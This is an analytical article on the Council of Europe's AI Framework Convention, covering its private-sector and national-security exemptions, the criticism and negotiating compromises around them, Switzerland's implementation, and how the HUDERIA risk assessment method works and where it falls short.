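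Other public figures have been more direct. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, also wrote for *TIME*, four months after the EU ratified the Convention. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI.

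Berset could make a similar case based on the Convention itself. Article 16 obliges parties to assess and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and a system that humans could no longer control might threaten the right to life. His statement in *TIME* that the law must address "the evolutions of AI still to come" is consistent with that reading.

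## Do the exemptions weaken the Convention, and how does Berset answer?

The exemptions weaken the Convention most in the private sector, where a state can ratify and still rely on companies' voluntary measures. Berset defends the treaty as "binding, but flexible" and points to practical tools, mainly HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's risk assessment method. HUDERIA can improve how an organisation assesses an AI system, but it does not require anyone to carry out an assessment.

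### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Article 3 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines "public authority" broadly, as covering public bodies at every level, including municipalities, and private persons who exercise official powers. A state must therefore hold a company that runs a public service under contract to the same standards as the ministry that hired it.

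For all other companies, a party can either apply the treaty's principles and its duties on remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. A party that chooses other measures must still address the risks that companies create, and the drafters say that merely acknowledging those risks is not enough. But they also accept "administrative and voluntary measures" and say that new legislation may not be necessary.

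Under a separate exemption, a party need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence service or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems intended for purposes other than national security. The Convention does not define national security, and it gives no international body the power to rule that a government has applied the term too broadly.

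The Convention excludes national defence completely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so they had little room to include defence. Other international law still applies to military AI.

The exemption for research and development is narrower. It covers systems that are not yet available for use, and it does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, for example when a developer tries out a system on real job applicants. Once a developer releases a system, the system's design and development must in principle comply with the Convention too.

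The treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states, so governments cannot add other exemptions. A federation that makes this reservation must still apply the Convention to its central government. Where a matter belongs to its provinces or constituent states and they have no constitutional duty to legislate, the federation only has to inform them of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act. The Convention might therefore not cover a welfare office run by a province, even though the office is a public authority.

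### The same screening system in two offices

Suppose a company sells software that scores people from their records. A welfare office uses the scores to decide which benefit claims to refuse, and a private employer uses them to decide whom to interview. The software was trained on past decisions and gives low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods. Both users are in a state that has ratified the Convention. The state chose "other appropriate measures" for companies and has only published a voluntary code for employers.

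| | Welfare office | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the system | The state must ensure that claimants can obtain enough to contest a refusal, where appropriate | The code may recommend it |
| Complaints | Claimants must have an effective way to complain to an authority | Applicants can use only the remedies in existing law |
| Risk management | The state must have measures to identify, monitor and reduce the risks | The employer decides whether to follow the code |
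| Oversight | An independent body must check compliance with the treaty's duties | The body can check only the measures that the state has chosen |

The rejected job applicant may still have a case under national discrimination or data protection law. But she first has to suspect that software rejected her and find out why. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". The treaty's duty to provide information would help with this problem, but it is among the duties the state has chosen not to extend to employers.

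The Convention would cover the employer if it were an agency recruiting civil servants for a ministry. If the employer were in the EU, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would cover its recruitment software once those rules apply. The gap therefore matters most outside the EU.

### What the critics said

Most of the criticism dates from the last months of the negotiations. On 5 March 2024, more than 30 civil society organisations signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024). They asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Angela Müller, head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, said that failing to protect people from companies' use of AI would give Big Tech "a blank check".

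The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, also opposed a blanket security exemption. ECNL's *Council of Europe Conference of INGOs releases position on national security* lists Access Now, Fair Trials and the Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft among those that endorsed its statement.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, was closer to the negotiations because it was part of the EU's delegation. Before the final meeting in March 2024, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity" to create a strong legal framework. It objected in particular to limiting the treaty to public bodies, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring parties to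 address private-sector risks, but it lets each party decide how.

That did not satisfy the Parliamentary Assembly, which welcomed the draft in April 2024 but objected that it treated companies more lightly than public bodies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that observed the negotiations, supports the treaty and wants it to cover the private sector fully. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* describes the unequal coverage as a potential "significant loophole".

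In *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (24 May 2024), published after the adoption, the Forum on Information and Democracy called on signatories to apply the Convention to companies. Any party can do this through its declaration, without an amendment.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, an Opinio Juris legal commentary of 5 November 2024, argues that the unclear duty for the private sector makes the law less predictable. It also calls the security exemption a blanket one, but misquotes it as covering "national interests", which would be much wider than the treaty's "national security interests". "Blanket" is still a fair description, because the exemption removes the treaty's own duties on documentation, risk management and oversight. The remaining condition is respect for human rights law, which governments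 are already bound by.

### Was flexibility the price of wide membership?

According to CADE, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Japan lobbied to restrict the treaty to public bodies, and the EU responded with a text that did not exempt companies by default. (CADE calls all five states observers, but the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe.) The final wording is a compromise, since no party gets the exemption automatically but every party may choose a lighter duty.

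Civil society organisations quoted in the online magazine *Republik* accused the negotiators of watering down the treaty under American pressure and said that Switzerland had helped. Datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* records that a member of the Swiss parliament put the accusation to the government in 2025 and asked whether the concession had been sensible when the United States might never ratify the treaty.

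The Federal Council replied on 14 May 2025 that Switzerland had achieved the aims of its negotiating mandate. It explained that the wording on private actors took account of different legal systems, particularly outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify, and that Switzerland's legal system also had its own particularities. It did not say whether the United States had applied pressure, but its answer confirms that negotiators loosened the text partly to accommodate non-European states and suggests that Switzerland had its own reasons to welcome this.

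Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, likewise finds in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the negotiating context affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. In a speech to a business and human rights forum, the Council of Europe (2025) gave a more legal defence, that states are the primary duty-bearers under international treaties. This is true, but it does not explain the lighter option, because a treaty can require states to regulate companies. This one does so for any party that chooses to apply the treaty's duties to companies.

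All five states that wanted a narrower treaty have signed the compromise text, but none has ratified it so far. They might not have signed a stricter text at all, though nobody can now test that. The drawback of the compromise is already visible, because European states can also choose the lighter option, and Ukraine has done so.

### Weak enforcement

The Convention has little enforcement to limit how far governments stretch these options. If two parties disagree about what it requires, under Article 29 they must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. Neither can force the other before a court or arbitrator. A party can also leave the treaty on little more than three months' notice.

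The Conference of the Parties can restrict a state's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for seriously violating the organisation's principles. It has no comparable sanction for a state that neglects the Convention. The parties also cannot easily close the private-sector gap, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

The reporting requirement puts some pressure on governments. Each party must report what it has done about private companies as well as public bodies, so a government that does the minimum has to disclose this to the other parties. The treaty has no rule on whether the public may read the reports.

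People in the Council of Europe's 46 member states have a stronger safeguard outside the Convention, because they can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, even over national security. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The court cannot hear complaints against Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay. The Convention's own enforcement therefore matters most for the non-European countries that its flexibility was meant to attract.

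### Switzerland's choice

Switzerland has yet to decide how much it will require of companies. In its reply of May 2025, the Federal Council said its rules would mainly affect state bodies, but it would also hold private actors accountable where necessary if their activities could affect fundamental rights. It ruled out a general AI product safety law modelled on the AI Act. It left open the possibility of rules for particular sectors and bans on certain practices, but considered it too early to name any.

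The government has discussed softer measures for much of the private sector. Swissinfo reported that these might include self-disclosure agreements or industry solutions. The communications office has since produced guidance for companies and associations on voluntary commitments, according to OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence*. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, told Swissinfo that this approach might be too weak for the EU and that Switzerland should align closely with the AI Act. Swiss companies that operate in the EU market must follow the Act anyway.

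Swiss data protection law already lets people request human review of certain decisions made entirely by software. That rule would probably not cover a recruiter who glances at a score from screening software and rejects the applicant, because a human made the decision. The Convention's provision on remedies also covers decisions "substantially informed" by an AI system, so it would cover the recruiter's decision if Switzerland applied it to companies.

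The bill, due by the end of 2026, should show which way the government leans. ETH Zurich and the Council of Europe's *Trustworthy AI for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law* (2026), the programme for the September anniversary conference, lists a panel representing the main interests: the director of the Federal Office of Justice, a member of parliament, the digital industry association Swico and Digitale Gesellschaft.

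### Berset's defence

Berset gave his fullest defence of the text at Davos in January 2026. He called the Convention "binding, but flexible" and said it took a risk-based approach, offered practical tools and was not meant to slow innovation or predict every future use of AI. He added that it covered a system's entire lifecycle because "risks are often built in early".

"Binding, but flexible" is accurate for public authorities, which have duties they cannot avoid and some freedom in how to meet them. For companies, the flexibility extends to whether the treaty's specific duties apply at all. The risk-based approach does not answer this criticism, because although Article 1 requires parties to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm, Article 3 first divides AI systems by who uses them. The state in the example can therefore treat the employer's screening software more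 lightly than the welfare office's, even if it is just as harmful.

His point about the lifecycle is stronger. The research exemption leaves out some of the early work in which risks arise, but a developer who releases a system cannot use the exemption to avoid scrutiny of its design.

Berset did not discuss the private-sector option at Davos, in his speech at UN headquarters or at EuroDIG, where Digital Watch transcribed his remarks. He came closest at Davos, where he said that companies "cannot stand aside" without specifying what the law should require of them. It is therefore unclear whether he considers the option a flaw or a reasonable compromise to gain more signatures.

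Berset conceded at Davos that "a Convention alone is not enough", and presented risk and impact assessments as its practical complement. He had earlier named HUDERIA at EuroDIG as a tool to help governments understand and manage AI's effects.

### How HUDERIA works

Berset inherited the treaty and most of HUDERIA. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original HUDERIA proposal for the committee that first studied a treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, ten weeks into his term. The methodology has four elements, which an organisation may reorder or use only in part.

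The first is a context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The welfare office would assemble a team of technical and other experts to describe what the screening software is for, whom it affects and what data it was trained on. The team would then look for conditions that make harm more likely. It would find several, since the software influences access to benefits, affects people who are already vulnerable and was trained on decisions that may have been biased. The team would also ask whether the office needs AI for this task or its existing procedure works better. If the risks outweigh the benefits, the team can recommend abandoning the system at this point. If the system poses little risk, the team can skip the remaining steps.

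The second element is stakeholder engagement. The office's team would first consider its own blind spots. Software engineers with permanent addresses, for instance, may not realise that a homeless claimant cannot supply the records the system expects. The office would then consult claimants and perhaps welfare advisers.

In the risk and impact assessment, the team judges the severity and probability of each harm. Severity depends on how serious the harm is (scale), how many people it affects and for how long (scope), and how far the office can restore people to their earlier situation (reversibility). If the office handles 20,000 eligible claims a year and the software wrongly rejects 3 per cent of them, that makes about 600 wrongful refusals a year. Each may leave someone unable to pay rent, and if they lose their home, a late payment will not restore it.

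HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining these judgments. A team can use numbers, a risk matrix or a written assessment. It should consider grave harm to a few people as well as lesser harm to many. This flexibility suits organisations of different sizes, but two teams could rate the same software differently.

The last element is the mitigation plan, which gives priority to avoiding harm, then to reducing it, then to restoring the position of the people affected, and finally to compensating them. The office could remove data that reveals a claimant's neighbourhood, require a caseworker to check every refusal and repay people it had wrongly rejected. It would then repeat the review as the software, the law or the population changed.

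The private employer could go through the same steps and find equally serious problems. One of the document's examples is a hiring tool that reproduces past discrimination, and it appears directly before a tool that social workers use to decide on benefits. HUDERIA also prompts users to consider systems that operate side by side. If many employers bought the same software, it could reject the same applicant for one job after another.

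### Why it cannot close the gap

The employer can also ignore HUDERIA, stop halfway or keep the results to itself. The method has no legal effect, and the Council of Europe says it is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". HUDERIA's supporting materials set no minimum standards either. Even the welfare office does not have to use the method, although the state must have some measures to manage the risks.

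HUDERIA is also unfinished. The Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the detailed COBRA materials a year later, but the Council of Europe still planned to develop the resources on stakeholder engagement during 2026. The Council of Europe's overview page, *HUDERIA*, describes no pilots, so it provides no evidence that the method changes decisions. Digital Watch reported that Jordi Ascensi-Sala, at a EuroDIG panel in 2025, spoke of making HUDERIA accessible to small companies and municipalities through training and shared knowledge libraries.

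Public purchasing could extend its influence. If the welfare office refused to buy the software without a HUDERIA assessment, the vendor might correct faults in the version it also sells to employers. But an employer would use the software on different people and for a different purpose, so it would still need its own assessment. A state could require employers to carry out that assessment using HUDERIA, but the duty would then come from national law, and the Convention does not require the state to pass such a law.
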